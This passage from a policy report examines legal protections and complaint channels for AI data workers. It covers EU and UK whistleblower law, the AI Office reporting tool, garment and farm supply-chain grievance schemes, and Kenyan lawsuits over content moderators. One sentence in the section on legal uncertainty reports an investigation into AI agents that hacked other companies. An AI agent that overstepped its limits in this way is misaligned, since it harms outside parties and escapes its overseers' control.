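The Directive's list of forbidden penalties suits data work well because, besides dismissal, it includes failure to renew a temporary contract, loss of income, negative performance assessments and blacklisting. Article 21 also overrides NDAs if the reporter reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. Employers can't use a contract to remove these rights, and member states must penalise anyone who hinders reporting. A covered rater could therefore report a breach despite an NDA as broad as Sama's.

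In court, the worker has to show only that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court presumes the harm was retaliation, and whoever caused it must prove they had justified grounds. Under section 806, by contrast, a US worker must first show that the report probably contributed to the employer's decision. The EU rule would especially help a freelancer whose tasks stop after a report.

The Directive also addresses clients that punish a whistleblower's employer, a problem US law largely leaves open. Retaliation under the Directive can come from parties other than the worker's own employer, and the forms it lists include ending a contract for goods or services early. Article 4 extends protection to colleagues who could suffer retaliation and to the company the whistleblower works for. If a developer dropped a labelling firm because an annotator had gone to an authority, the firm might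 have its own claim.

The firm would still find it hard to win. The presumption of retaliation refers to harm suffered by the person who reported, so the firm might have to prove the developer's motive. A client that ended all its contracts with a supplier, as Alphabet did with Appen, could cite that as evidence of a commercial motive. The firm might also decide not to sue a company that could give it work again.

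### Breaches of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act and to the people who make them. This protection began on 2 August 2026, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). Before then, people who reported AI problems could rely on the Directive only if another law it covered, such as one on product safety or privacy, also applied. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, argued that product-safety rules might already cover some AI concerns, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. His argument still matters for anyone whose employer punished them for a report made before 2 August 2026.

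*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems and so reduced the number of breaches that someone can report now. It did not change article 87 or its starting date.

Since 2 December 2026, the amendments have also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider that didn't design its system for this purpose can still break the bans if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A data worker in the EU who saw the same kind of material as data workers at xAI could now report missing safeguards as a breach.

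### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The EU's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, launched an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page says the tool is for people with a professional connection to those developers or to providers of other AI systems that the office supervises. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) says this group includes contractors and suppliers. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* says the tool also accepts reports about deployers of systems under the office's supervision.

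Users can write in any official EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets the office ask questions and send updates without learning who the person is. This would suit an annotator whose only evidence is their memory of what was on the screen, since the office could ask for details the annotator hadn't thought to include. According to Pingen, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within 14 whether it is responsible for the case. It should give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

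The 14-day answer matters because the AI Office and national authorities supervise different systems. The office supervises general-purpose models, most AI systems built by the company that made the underlying model, and AI in very large online platforms. National authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office might handle the case if the clinics' chatbot gave wrong doses because of the model, but a national authority would handle it if the fault lay in how the clinics had connected the chatbot to their records. The engineer may not know which fault caused the problem. AIWI reports that the office refers cases outside its remit to national channels.

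Only three AI Office staff members receive the reports, according to AIWI, which gave limited advice on the tool's policies. The office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). It gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It can therefore ask a developer about an annotator's claim, which the annotator's own employer may be reluctant to do.

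### The engineer and the annotator

If the clinics are in the EU, the Directive protects their engineer well, provided there is a breach to report, such as a breach of medical-device law or of the developer's duty to disclose the model's limitations. The clinics could not lawfully punish the engineer for reporting to an authority, and the developer could not lawfully respond by cutting off the clinics. The engineer could also report anonymously through the whistleblower tool, whereas the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires a name and contact details.

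The annotator in Nairobi can also use the tool, but AIWI writes that people working outside the EU get no EU protection from retaliation. It reads the Directive as protecting people whose contracts fall under EU law. No court ruling supports this reading, and the Directive's articles don't state a territorial limit. The preamble includes citizens of non-EU countries among the people protected, though that would help a Kenyan rater working in Berlin more than one working in Nairobi.

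If the outsourcing firm dismissed the annotator, the obvious place to sue would be Kenya, where a court would normally apply Kenyan law, not the Directive. A Kenyan court might at least hear a claim against the client. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed former Facebook moderators' cases against Meta to go ahead, although they concerned dismissals and working conditions.

The annotator might have a better chance in an EU court if the developer were based in the EU and had asked the outsourcing firm to remove them. A French court, for example, could enforce a judgment against a developer in Paris. But the annotator would need a lawyer in France and would have to persuade the court that French whistleblower law applied. Anonymity is the annotator's main protection until a court accepts such a claim.

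| Person | Report to an authority | Report straight to the developer | Retaliation by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher at the developer | Protected | Protected | Forbidden |
| Freelance red-teamer | Protected | Protected if the channel is open to freelancers | Forbidden |
| Evaluator's employee | Protected | Protected if the channel is open to suppliers' workers | Forbidden, including against the evaluator |
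| Annotator in Nairobi | Probably not protected | Probably not protected | Unclear |
| Engineer at a deployer | Protected | Unclear | Forbidden after a protected report, including against the deployer |

The table assumes that the report concerns a breach the Directive covers and that everyone except the annotator works in the EU.

### Dangers that break no listed law

The Directive covers areas including product safety, public health, consumer protection, privacy and network security. In a 2019 note, the Council of the EU described the Directive's list of laws as exhaustive and said it leaves out worker protection. A rater's complaint about unpaid waiting time therefore falls outside the Directive. A concern that rushed ratings make a model unsafe may also fall outside, unless the rater can connect it to a breach, such as a false statement by the developer about its training data.

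The definition of a breach includes acts that are lawful but defeat the purpose of a covered law. For example, a developer might commit a breach by splitting a product in two to avoid a safety rule. But the whistleblower still has to point to a rule whose purpose the company defeated.

The AI Office's tool covers a wider range of reports than the Directive. According to the Commission, as quoted by AIWI, the tool accepts reports about activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", even if they may not breach the AI Act. Someone could therefore submit a report that the tool accepts and have no legal protection if their employer found out.

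Uncertainty about the law may help some whistleblowers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Lawyers disputed whether the AI Act applied. An employee who reported such an incident would need only reasonable grounds to believe that the Directive covered it, and the lawyers' disagreement would make that belief easier to defend.

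### National laws and the British alternative

Member states can protect more people and more kinds of report than the Directive requires. France's 2022 whistleblower law opens a company's internal channel to the staff of its contracting partners and their subcontractors. It also protects reports of a threat to the public interest even when nobody has broken a law. A rater at a French data vendor could therefore be much surer of protection when reporting false medical advice to a developer in France. Germany's 2023 law stays closer to the minimum. Companies must open their channels to their own employees and agency workers, but can choose whether to open them to anyone else.

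Some countries were slow to pass these laws. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for missing the 2021 deadline, and four other countries to pay smaller sums. According to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act may also arrive late in some countries. It is unclear how often suppliers' workers have used these national laws.

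The United Kingdom, no longer bound by EU law, protects whistleblowers under the Employment Rights Act 1996. For whistleblowing, the Act defines "worker" more broadly than most employment law does, to include agency staff and others whom one company supplies to another. A company that largely sets such a person's terms can count as their employer even if another firm pays them, so a rater whom a staffing firm supplied to a data vendor might have a claim against the vendor. The definition usually excludes people who run their own business, so a freelance red-teamer may be better protected under the Directive.

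British law also protects reports of a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. Workers who reasonably believe that another company is mainly responsible can report the danger directly to that company. A British rater could therefore email Google's safety team about a dangerous answer from Google's model. The US bill does not clearly protect such a report.

The rater can report a problem outside the companies involved to a body on the government's list of prescribed bodies. Each body covers particular subjects. The Information Commissioner handles personal data, for example, and the Health and Safety Executive handles workplace safety. The rater must reasonably believe that the problem is within the body's remit and that the information is substantially true. The right body may not be obvious when the problem is a chatbot's false medical advice.

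## Complaint mechanisms in garment, farm and other labour supply chains

Whistleblower laws seldom protect workers in another country, so the annotator in Nairobi has little protection beyond anonymity. Garment workers have been in a similar position for decades. A sewing-machine operator in Dhaka works for a local factory, but the foreign brand that buys the clothes sets the price and delivery date, and the factory may not survive without its orders. Unions, brands and governments have built several kinds of grievance mechanism to bring such a worker's complaint to the buyer. These mostly handle labour grievances, but some have run for more than ten years and have published the outcomes.

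### The UN's eight tests

The usual standard for judging these mechanisms is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They aren't legally binding. Under principle 29, a company should set up or join a mechanism for people it may harm, so that it can deal with problems early. Principle 30 asks the same of schemes that companies run jointly with others. Principle 31 sets eight tests of an effective mechanism, which grew out of five pilot projects, according to Shift (2011), a nonprofit that specialises in the principles. In plain terms, a mechanism should be:

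- legitimate: the people it is meant for trust it, and someone answers for its fairness
- accessible: those people know about it and get help with obstacles such as language, cost and fear of reprisal
- predictable: they know the steps, the rough deadlines and the possible outcomes in advance
- equitable: they can get the information and advice they need to argue with a company on fair terms
- transparent: its staff keep both sides informed and publish enough about results to earn confidence
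- compatible with rights: its outcomes respect international human rights
- a source of learning: its staff use past complaints to prevent new ones
- based on dialogue: the company consults users about the design and tries to settle complaints by talking

The last test applies only to mechanisms that companies run themselves.

Most of the tests concern procedure, so a mechanism can do well on them without helping many people. Harrison and Wielga (2023), in *Grievance Mechanisms in Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, studied schemes in which companies and other groups, such as unions or charities, jointly set standards. Of the 26 schemes they found with a grievance mechanism, 20 published nothing about the complaints they had received. One of the other six, the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, certifies plantations and is among the best performers on the UN tests. In more than ten years it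 had taken 39 human rights complaints, and only one had led to anything that might count as a remedy.

No official body checks whether schemes that claim to follow the principles actually do. Bonsucro, which certifies sugar, says it has brought its complaint mechanism into line with them. But the outside body that handles its complaints has funding to judge only three a year, in an industry that employs huge numbers of field workers.

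### Buyers' own hotlines

In the simplest arrangement, a brand gives its suppliers' workers a phone number or an app. The factory's managers usually answer first, and the brand's staff can step in if the answer is poor. The brand pays for the system and decides how hard to press the supplier.

Labor Solutions, a company that sells complaint systems, reports that the channel for workers at adidas's suppliers received 47,200 grievances in 2025. It puts the resolution rate at 99% and worker satisfaction at 79%. The largest category was internal communication, with about 13,300 cases, followed by benefits and general facilities. Workers evidently use a convenient channel for everyday problems. But a query about a benefit counts as resolved once someone has answered it, so the 99% is a poor guide to how adidas would handle a supplier that had fired someone for organising a union.

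Outsiders can rarely check such figures. Harrison and Wielga note that most companies publish too little about their own mechanisms for anyone to study them, and that researchers who got enough information about a few were generally very disappointed by the results.

### Fair Wear and the Fair Labor Association

Fair Wear, based in the Netherlands, and the Fair Labor Association (FLA), based in the United States, take complaints about factories that supply their member brands. Fair Wear had 147 members when Harrison and Wielga studied it, and the FLA had just over 60.

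Fair Wear requires its members to post an information sheet for workers at every supplier and to run a training session for each new supplier in the first year of business. Workers, managers, local unions and local charities can complain, according to a guide by FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups. They can do so only if local routes, such as the factory's own procedure or the labour courts, are unfair, ineffective or out of reach. A complaints handler takes the call in the local language and works on the case with Fair Wear's staff and the brand, which presses the factory to fix the problem. Fair Wear then checks that the worker received the remedy.

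The FLA concentrates on larger disputes, and its complainants are usually unions. It can send an outside investigator, and if the investigator finds a breach of its standards, the FLA draws up a plan to correct it. Both schemes get results mainly by asking brands to press their suppliers.

Few workers use either the Fair Wear or the Fair Labor Association (FLA) scheme. Fair Wear had 433 human rights complaints with a known outcome between 2009 and the end of 2020, and the FLA had 66 between 2013 and August 2021. More recently, Fair Wear reported 102 "grievance findings" in a year across supply chains with more than 1.3 million workers, or about one for every 12,700 workers. Its members had resolved 46% of them. The FLA's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists seven resolved complaints, although a single FLA case can affect thousands of people. The seven investigations the FLA conducted or closed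 that year affected more than 6,800 workers and led to $300,000 in severance pay.

The pattern of complaints suggests reasons for low numbers other than well-run factories. The FLA had received no complaints from China and few from Vietnam, although both countries make huge amounts of clothing. Neither has independent unions, which are the main users of the FLA's complaint mechanism. Fair Wear had very few complaints from Eastern Europe, where its staff thought workers hesitated to use the mechanism.

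Winning a case doesn't always bring a remedy. The FLA found a violation in 25 cases, and Harrison and Wielga were able to ask complainants or other informed people about 19 of them. In eight, the complainants had received nothing. In the other 11, they had received some benefit, but it often didn't cover serious losses, such as the wages dismissed workers missed while waiting for a decision.

In two of the cases, workers got only a partial remedy. A factory in Guatemala closed and reportedly paid its workers less than 10% of what it owed them. After pressure from the FLA and others, Gap and Hanesbrands, which had bought from the factory, contributed enough to bring the total to nearly half. In the Dominican Republic, a factory rehired six workers it had dismissed for trying to form a union. Less than a year later, the union complained again that managers were trying to drive its members out,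 and the dispute continued for years.

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), based on a decade of research into 40 such schemes in many industries, was more critical. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs* (2020), MSI Integrity concluded that the schemes "are not effective tools for holding corporations accountable for abuses" and do not give victims access to remedy. It still saw a role for them in learning and in building trust between companies and their critics. A reply on the website of the Harvard International Human Rights Clinic cautioned against giving up on the schemes too soon, noting that the pandemic had exposed fatal weaknesses in national and global governance too.

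Complainants' views support part of that reply. Union representatives in Turkey and India told Harrison and Wielga that courts and labour ministries there were not receptive to their claims and that the FLA was a welcome resource. Almost every complainant said they would use the FLA again, including those unhappy with the outcome. Some complainants in Latin America thought corporate interests dominated the FLA and that it could have pressed the brands harder.

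The verdict also fits some schemes much better than others. The palm oil roundtable, Bonsucro and the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood, judge complaints against their own member companies. In all six cases where the Forest Stewardship Council upheld a complaint, it expelled the company. Palm oil companies sometimes left the roundtable or sold the disputed plantation to a company outside it. Either way, the scheme lost its power over the company, and the villagers who had complained about their land usually got nothing. Fair Wear and the FLA do better because the accused factory depends on a member for its income. But a buyer accused over its own product, as an AI developer might be, could leave the scheme.

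### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared in the building the day before, and workers were afraid to go in, but factory managers ordered them back to work. The workers had no way to report the danger to anyone who could overrule the managers.

Within weeks, global unions and clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which more than 190 brands eventually joined. Brands contributed up to $500,000 each, depending on their size, and promised to maintain their orders from the country for two years. The Accord legally bound them, unlike the members of Fair Wear or the FLA, and a union could take a brand to arbitration and then ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the result.

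A complaint begins when a worker or a union contacts the Accord's staff, anonymously if they wish. The staff first decide whether it concerns health and safety at a factory on the Accord's list. If it does, they investigate, and they can call on the engineers who inspect the buildings. They then tell the factory what to correct and by when. If the factory refuses, it gets formal warnings, and eventually every brand in the agreement must stop buying from it, which is a much bigger threat than losing one customer.

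The International Labor Rights Forum's *Calling for Remedy* (2019) concluded from case records and worker interviews that the Accord's complaint mechanism protected workers, and stressed that it operated alongside the independent inspectors. The Forum was not neutral, because it had signed the Accord as a witness. Harrison and Wielga give the fullest outside comparison of the Accord with voluntary schemes, but for the Accord and Fair Wear they had to rely on the schemes' own records of whether workers received anything.

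| | Fair Wear | Fair Labor Association | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2009–2020 | 2013–August 2021 | 2016–September 2021 |
| Complaints | 433 | 66 | 2,027 |
| Accepted as within the rules | 400 | 44 | 960 |
| Settled between the parties | 38 | 3 | 249 |
| Upheld | 243 | 25 | 410 |
| Upheld, with some remedy | 206 | 17 | 410 |
| Average time to close | 6.9 months | 8.4 months | Not reported |

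The Accord received far more complaints than the others, all from one country, after staff handed out booklets with its phone number at meetings for all workers. But it turned away more than half because they were not about health and safety. A fifth of its complaints ended with a ruling for the worker and a remedy, compared with nearly half at Fair Wear. A worker who calls a safety line about unpaid wages and is turned away may not call again about a blocked fire exit.

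The RMG Sustainability Council has run the worker complaints mechanism for Bangladesh's garment factories since June 2020. *Expansion of the Worker Complaints Mechanism in Bangladesh* (2025), published by the International Accord, the successor to the Bangladesh Accord, reports more than 4,000 health and safety complaints to date. Remedies included reinstatement, maternity pay, sick leave and compensation for injuries and deaths. The International Accord also announced plans for the mechanism to accept complaints about wages, overtime, contracts and severance, starting with about 1,000 factories in November 2025 and including all the others from May 2026.

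Just Style reported that the association of Bangladeshi garment exporters opposed the change. By 4 February 2026 the expansion was on hold, pending a phased plan approved by the council's board. Factory owners have as many seats on that board as the brands and the unions do. The original Accord gave them no such role, so the mechanism has become less independent of the companies it investigates.

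It is hard to say how much the Accord itself improved workers' lives. Bossavie, Cho and Heath, in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, estimated the combined effect of all the reforms that followed Rana Plaza. According to their VoxEU column, they used six rounds of Bangladesh's labour force survey, from 2003 to 2016, to compare garment workers with similar groups in other industries. Women's wages and working conditions improved, but the gains were short-lived. The study couldn't separate the Accord's effects from those of the other reforms, or the complaints line's effects from those of the building inspections.

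### The Fair Food Program

The Fair Food Program began in Florida's tomato fields in 2010, after years of campaigning by the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation. Fourteen large food buyers have signed binding agreements with the coalition to pay a small premium, originally a penny per pound of tomatoes, and to stop buying from any participating farm that the programme suspends. Most of the premium goes to the workers.

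The programme's monitor, the Fair Food Standards Council, runs a 24-hour hotline, and its number is on every payslip. A complaint moves through these steps:

1. An investigator who speaks the worker's language takes the call and gathers evidence. The monitor has access to the farm's managers, fields, housing and payroll.
2. If the farm has broken the programme's code, the investigator and the farm agree on a correction, such as back pay, a repair or the dismissal of a supervisor. A farm that disagrees can go to arbitration, which had happened only once by 2024.
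3. A farm that doesn't carry out the correction goes on probation and can then be suspended. Forced labour or child labour leads to immediate suspension.
4. All participating buyers stop purchasing from a suspended farm until it has fixed the problem and passed a new audit.

The monitor can find problems that workers don't know about. Its auditors interview at least half the workers present at each location they visit, and the monitor follows up with a plan to correct what they find. Farms must also hold monthly health and safety meetings with a worker from every crew and report the decisions to all the crews.

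The Fair Food Standards Council's *2024 State of the Program Report* (2025) counts 4,302 hotline complaints between November 2011 and September 2024. Investigators confirmed a breach of the code in 32% of them. In another 31% they confirmed no breach, but the farm still agreed to a solution. They rejected 15% as invalid, and most of the rest were requests for information, concerned farms outside the programme or couldn't be investigated.

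Workers use this channel much more than they use Fair Wear's. The programme covers just over 20,000 workers and received 284 complaints in the 2023–24 season, or about one for every 70 workers. Workers also prefer to complain to the monitor rather than to their employer. That season the monitor received 231 complaints directly and farms received 14, even though most farms that have been in the programme for several years run complaint procedures that meet its standards.

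The monitor also resolves complaints faster than Fair Wear, which took nearly seven months on average. It resolved 54% within two weeks and another 19% within a month. Speed matters on farms because many pickers leave when the season ends. But the monitor has slowed down, from resolving 73% of complaints within two weeks in the 2013–14 season to only 44% ten years later, when 40% took four weeks or more. It says that recent complaints are less serious and that negotiating a solution takes longer when nobody has clearly broken the code. The programme has also been adding farms quickly, which may have stretched its staff.

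The threat of lost orders seems to have worked even though the programme has rarely carried it out. The programme has suspended farms eight times, six of them in its first three seasons and none since 2019, and it has never suspended the same farm twice. A suspended farm can win its customers back by fixing the problem, so its workers are more likely to keep their jobs than if a buyer left for good.

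Before Pacific Tomato Growers became the first farm to join, Whole Foods had stopped buying from it over its past ties to labour contractors who had held workers in forced labour, ProPublica reported. Whole Foods later resumed buying. Pacific had begun to change before it lost any orders, so pressure from customers wasn't its only reason for changing.

The programme requires farms to hire pickers directly instead of through labour contractors, who were responsible for many of the worst abuses. "If you're using labor contractors, you have zero visibility," Pacific's chief executive, Jon Esformes, told ProPublica. Hiring directly costs more, especially for small farms whose owners don't speak Spanish, which is one reason some farms don't join the programme.

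Retaliation has continued, but at a low level. The monitor's tables list 108 confirmed cases over 13 seasons, mostly in the early years. The monitor reports that 91% of farms had no further cases after four seasons. On the other 9%, one or two supervisors were responsible, and no worker was dismissed.

The monitor produced almost all of these figures, and it has an interest in the programme's success. Farms' average compliance score rises from 54 out of 100 when they join to 91 after ten seasons, but the later figure includes only farms that stayed that long. Susan Marquis wrote a favourable comparison of the programme with voluntary schemes, which Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2023) published. She had also written an admiring book about the coalition, and she is one of the experts ProPublica quotes.

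The most independent evidence concerns health. In *Worker-Driven Social Responsibility and Infant Health*, Rubalcaba and Ortega (2025) analysed US birth records from 2006 to 2018 and found that foreign-born mothers from Latin America had fewer underweight babies where the programme had been adopted. *New Research Links Better Pay and Safer Conditions to Healthier Babies*, in the trade magazine The Packer, puts the reduction in risk at 10% and credits the programme with raising workers' incomes by 24%. The article calls this a direct link, which is stronger wording than the study uses. Even if the programme caused the improvement, higher pay, rather than the hotline, could account for much of it.

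Its main weakness is its small size. According to ProPublica, about 50 farms take part, out of nearly two million in the United States, and most of the buyers apply it to only a few crops. Kroger and Wendy's have not joined despite shareholder proposals and marches. Recent growth has depended partly on subsidies that the US agriculture department began offering in 2024 to farms that join. The subsidies can attract more farms, but the hotline will have less force if those farms' customers haven't signed.

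### Complaints to governments

Governments offer complaint routes that don't depend on whether a brand joins a scheme. According to the commentary in Shift's *Pillar 3*, the UN principles call for these routes in addition to courts because even well-funded courts can't handle every alleged abuse, and some people prefer another process.

The oldest complaint mechanism is the network of National Contact Points. About 50 governments have adopted the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, and each must run an office that takes complaints about breaches. Unions and campaign groups file most of the complaints, often in the country where the buyer has its headquarters. The office decides whether a complaint deserves further examination, offers to mediate and publishes a statement at the end. Filing is free, and the complaint can concern a supplier several steps away from the buyer in the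 supply chain.

A National Contact Point can't order a company to pay anyone, or even to take part in mediation. A few governments add some pressure. Canada, for example, can withdraw diplomatic support abroad from a company that refuses to cooperate. The offices can also take complaints about private schemes. After Bonsucro rejected a complaint from Cambodian villagers who said a sugar company had violently taken their land, their supporters filed a complaint against Bonsucro with the British office in 2019.

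Germany's supply-chain act, in force since 2023, requires companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country to have a complaint procedure. Under section 8, people must be able to report human rights and environmental risks in the company's own business and at its direct suppliers, and section 9 extends this to indirect suppliers. The company must publish the procedure's rules, confirm that it has received a report and discuss it with the person who made it. The people handling reports must be impartial and not bound by instructions, and the company must protect people from punishment for using the procedure.

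The company still investigates its own supply chain and pays for the procedure, so this resembles a buyer's hotline backed by a regulator. An affected worker can ask that regulator, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control, to step in. It can order changes and impose fines of up to 2% of worldwide turnover for the largest companies, but it cannot award the worker compensation. In September 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill that would end companies' yearly reports under the act and limit fines to serious breaches, while keeping the complaint procedure. Without the reports, outsiders would find it harder to tell whether anyone uses the procedure.

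The EU's due-diligence directive will create a similar duty, but the 2026 amendments delayed it and cut the number of companies it covers. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. They must comply from July 2029. Workers, unions and campaign groups will be able to complain about harm at direct and indirect suppliers, ask for a meeting with the company and receive reasons for its decision. Companies may share a complaints procedure instead of each building their own.

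Member states must be able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The amendments removed an EU-wide rule on when victims can sue for damages, so a worker's chance of compensation will depend on national law.

| Mechanism | Who investigates | What makes a company comply | Protection from retaliation | Reach below the direct supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's hotline | The supplier or the buyer | The buyer's own pressure | Up to the buyer | Up to the buyer |
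| Fair Wear | The scheme's staff | Pressure from member brands | Mainly confidentiality | Limited to factories producing for members |
| Fair Labor Association | The scheme or an outside expert | Pressure from member brands | Can seek reinstatement | Limited to factories producing for members |
| Bangladesh Accord and its successor | Agreement's staff, now the Sustainability Council's | All signatories stop buying | Anonymity; retaliation over safety is itself a valid complaint | Limited to listed factories |
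| Fair Food Program | An independent monitor | All participating buyers stop buying | Banned by the code, which the monitor enforces | Bans labour contractors as employers |
| National Contact Points | A government office | Publicity | Cannot order it | Yes |
| German act | The buyer, under a regulator | Fines | The buyer must provide it | Yes |
| EU directive | The buyer, under a regulator | Fines, from 2029 | The buyer must take reasonable steps | Yes |

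The government routes have the widest formal reach. The two binding agreements give a complainant an investigator from outside both companies and a credible threat against the employer, but they cover much less. For example, if a garment factory secretly passes an order to an unlisted workshop, the Accord does not cover the workshop's workers.

### What the results depend on

The best evidence that a buyer's pressure can change conditions at a supplier comes from an experiment in Bangladeshi garment factories, reported in Boudreau's *Multinational enforcement of labor law*. The factories' foreign customers had agreed to enforce a law requiring worker safety committees, and a randomly chosen group of factories came under this enforcement first. Those factories complied better with the law and became safer, with no sign of a large loss of efficiency. The improvement came from well-managed factories,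 while in badly managed ones safety didn't improve and workers became less satisfied with their jobs. The experiment tested committees, not hotlines, but it suggests that a buyer's pressure achieves little if the supplier's managers can't carry out the change.

Evidence on complaint mechanisms themselves is only correlational. Harrison and Wielga found that the three garment schemes delivered remedies far more often than the three schemes that judge their own members, and they attribute this to the brands' power over factories. Their explanation is convincing, but they studied only six schemes. The two groups also handled different disputes, and it is easier for a factory to pay a missing month's wages than for a palm oil company to give back a plantation.

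The added benefit of the binding contracts is less clear. Workers got some remedy in 58% of the cases that staff decided at the Accord and 57% at Fair Wear. But according to the schemes' own records, every upheld complaint at the Accord led to a remedy, compared with 85% at Fair Wear. The figure at the FLA was 68%, based partly on interviews. Factories that could lose all their main customers may be less inclined to ignore a ruling, but the Accord's complaints were also limited to health and safety, and nobody outside the Accord could ask the workers whether they had been paid.

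Outreach is probably the main reason some schemes hear from more workers. The Accord, Fair Wear and the Fair Food Program all train workers or advertise their phone numbers at the workplace, and all three receive more complaints than the FLA, which does less to reach individual workers. The number of complaints alone is a poor measure of success, since it can rise when conditions get worse or when workers start to trust the hotline. In the Fair Food Program's first four seasons, complaints rose from 107 to 524 a year while farms' compliance was improving, so growing trust is the more likely explanation.

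All the garment schemes ask brands to press factories to stop abuses that the brands' own orders may have caused, a weakness that better outreach can't fix. For example, a brand that demands a large order at short notice may cause the forced overtime that workers later report. Fair Wear has a formal process for checking whether the brand contributed to the problem in a complaint, but researchers have not yet tested how well it works. The Fair Food Program addresses part of the problem by making buyers pay more for tomatoes.

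## Designs for a channel shared by several companies

AI data work has no equivalent of the Bangladesh Accord or the Fair Food Program, in which many buyers bind themselves to one complaints system. It does have voluntary standards, new unions, several lawsuits in Kenya and two international texts from 2026. Nearly all of these deal with labour grievances, but they also matter for safety concerns, because an annotator who can lose a job overnight is unlikely to report a dangerous model.

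### Standards and unions in data work

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and campaign groups, has written guidelines for companies that buy data work. Its article *AI and Human Rights* says the industry is slow to change because several teams inside each buyer, and several companies along the chain, make decisions that affect workers. For example, a five-minute limit on fact-checking could result when one team at the developer sets a deadline, another negotiates the price, and the vendor works out how many minutes that leaves. *AI and Human Rights* argues that treating data workers badly also makes AI systems less safe, but it proposes better working conditions rather than a way for workers to report an unsafe model.

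Fairwork scores online platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Its management standard includes a fair process for appealing penalties, which could help a rater whose account is suspended after they report a safety concern. None of the five categories covers the safety of what clients build.

The eight protocols in UNI Global Union's *Tech Workers Rising* are meant to protect content moderators from harm at work. They include limits on exposure to harmful material, counselling and permanent contracts. Elected health and safety committees would audit the workplace, but only for hazards to moderators. Two of the protocols would indirectly help moderators report other safety concerns. Realistic quotas would give them time to write a report, and permanent contracts would stop an employer from getting rid of them by letting a contract expire.

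In Kenya, the African Content Moderators Union and the Data Labelers Association campaign for fair pay, transparent contracts, psychological support and safer workplaces, according to AlgorithmWatch. Workers may trust these groups more than any company hotline, though neither was set up to test models. A Kenyan data labeller quoted in IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025) said the only place to take a dispute was the supervisor, "which has not been effective".

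The OECD (2026) goes further towards addressing safety concerns in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It asks companies, including data annotation firms, to find, prevent and remedy harm that they cause or that their business relationships link them to. A false medical answer could count as such harm. The guidance is voluntary and gives the annotator no protection, but a union could cite it in a complaint to a National Contact Point because it explains how to follow the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. TUAC criticises the guidance on behalf of trade unions in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, and OECD Watch objects in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that it fails to identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment.

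The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, adopted the first global treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, and the United States voted against it, according to Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it. The subjects listed in Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) are all labour matters: pay, safety and health, social security, algorithmic management and the classification of workers. The treaty applies to both employees and the self-employed, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026), so it could help a freelancer locked out by a platform's software. It may help the annotator in Nairobi less, because an outsourcing firm with an office and team leaders might not count as a digital labour platform.

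### Whether Meta answers for its suppliers' workers

Lawsuits in Kenya are testing whether a court there can hold a foreign technology company responsible for what happens at its supplier. Daniel Motaung, the moderator Sama dismissed in 2019, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. A month later, the companies' lawyers asked the court to stop him from speaking publicly about the case, according to Nothias in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*.

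In March 2023, 183 other moderators sued over losing their jobs when Meta moved the work away from Sama. They alleged that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire anyone from Sama. If that is true, Meta, the client, blacklisted them, and no promise from Sama, their employer, could have prevented it.

Meta argued that it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. A judge nevertheless called Meta their "true employer" at an early stage of the case, partly because they reviewed posts in Facebook's own software. By that reasoning, an annotator who works in a developer's labelling tool would have a better case against the developer than one who uses the outsourcing firm's platform.

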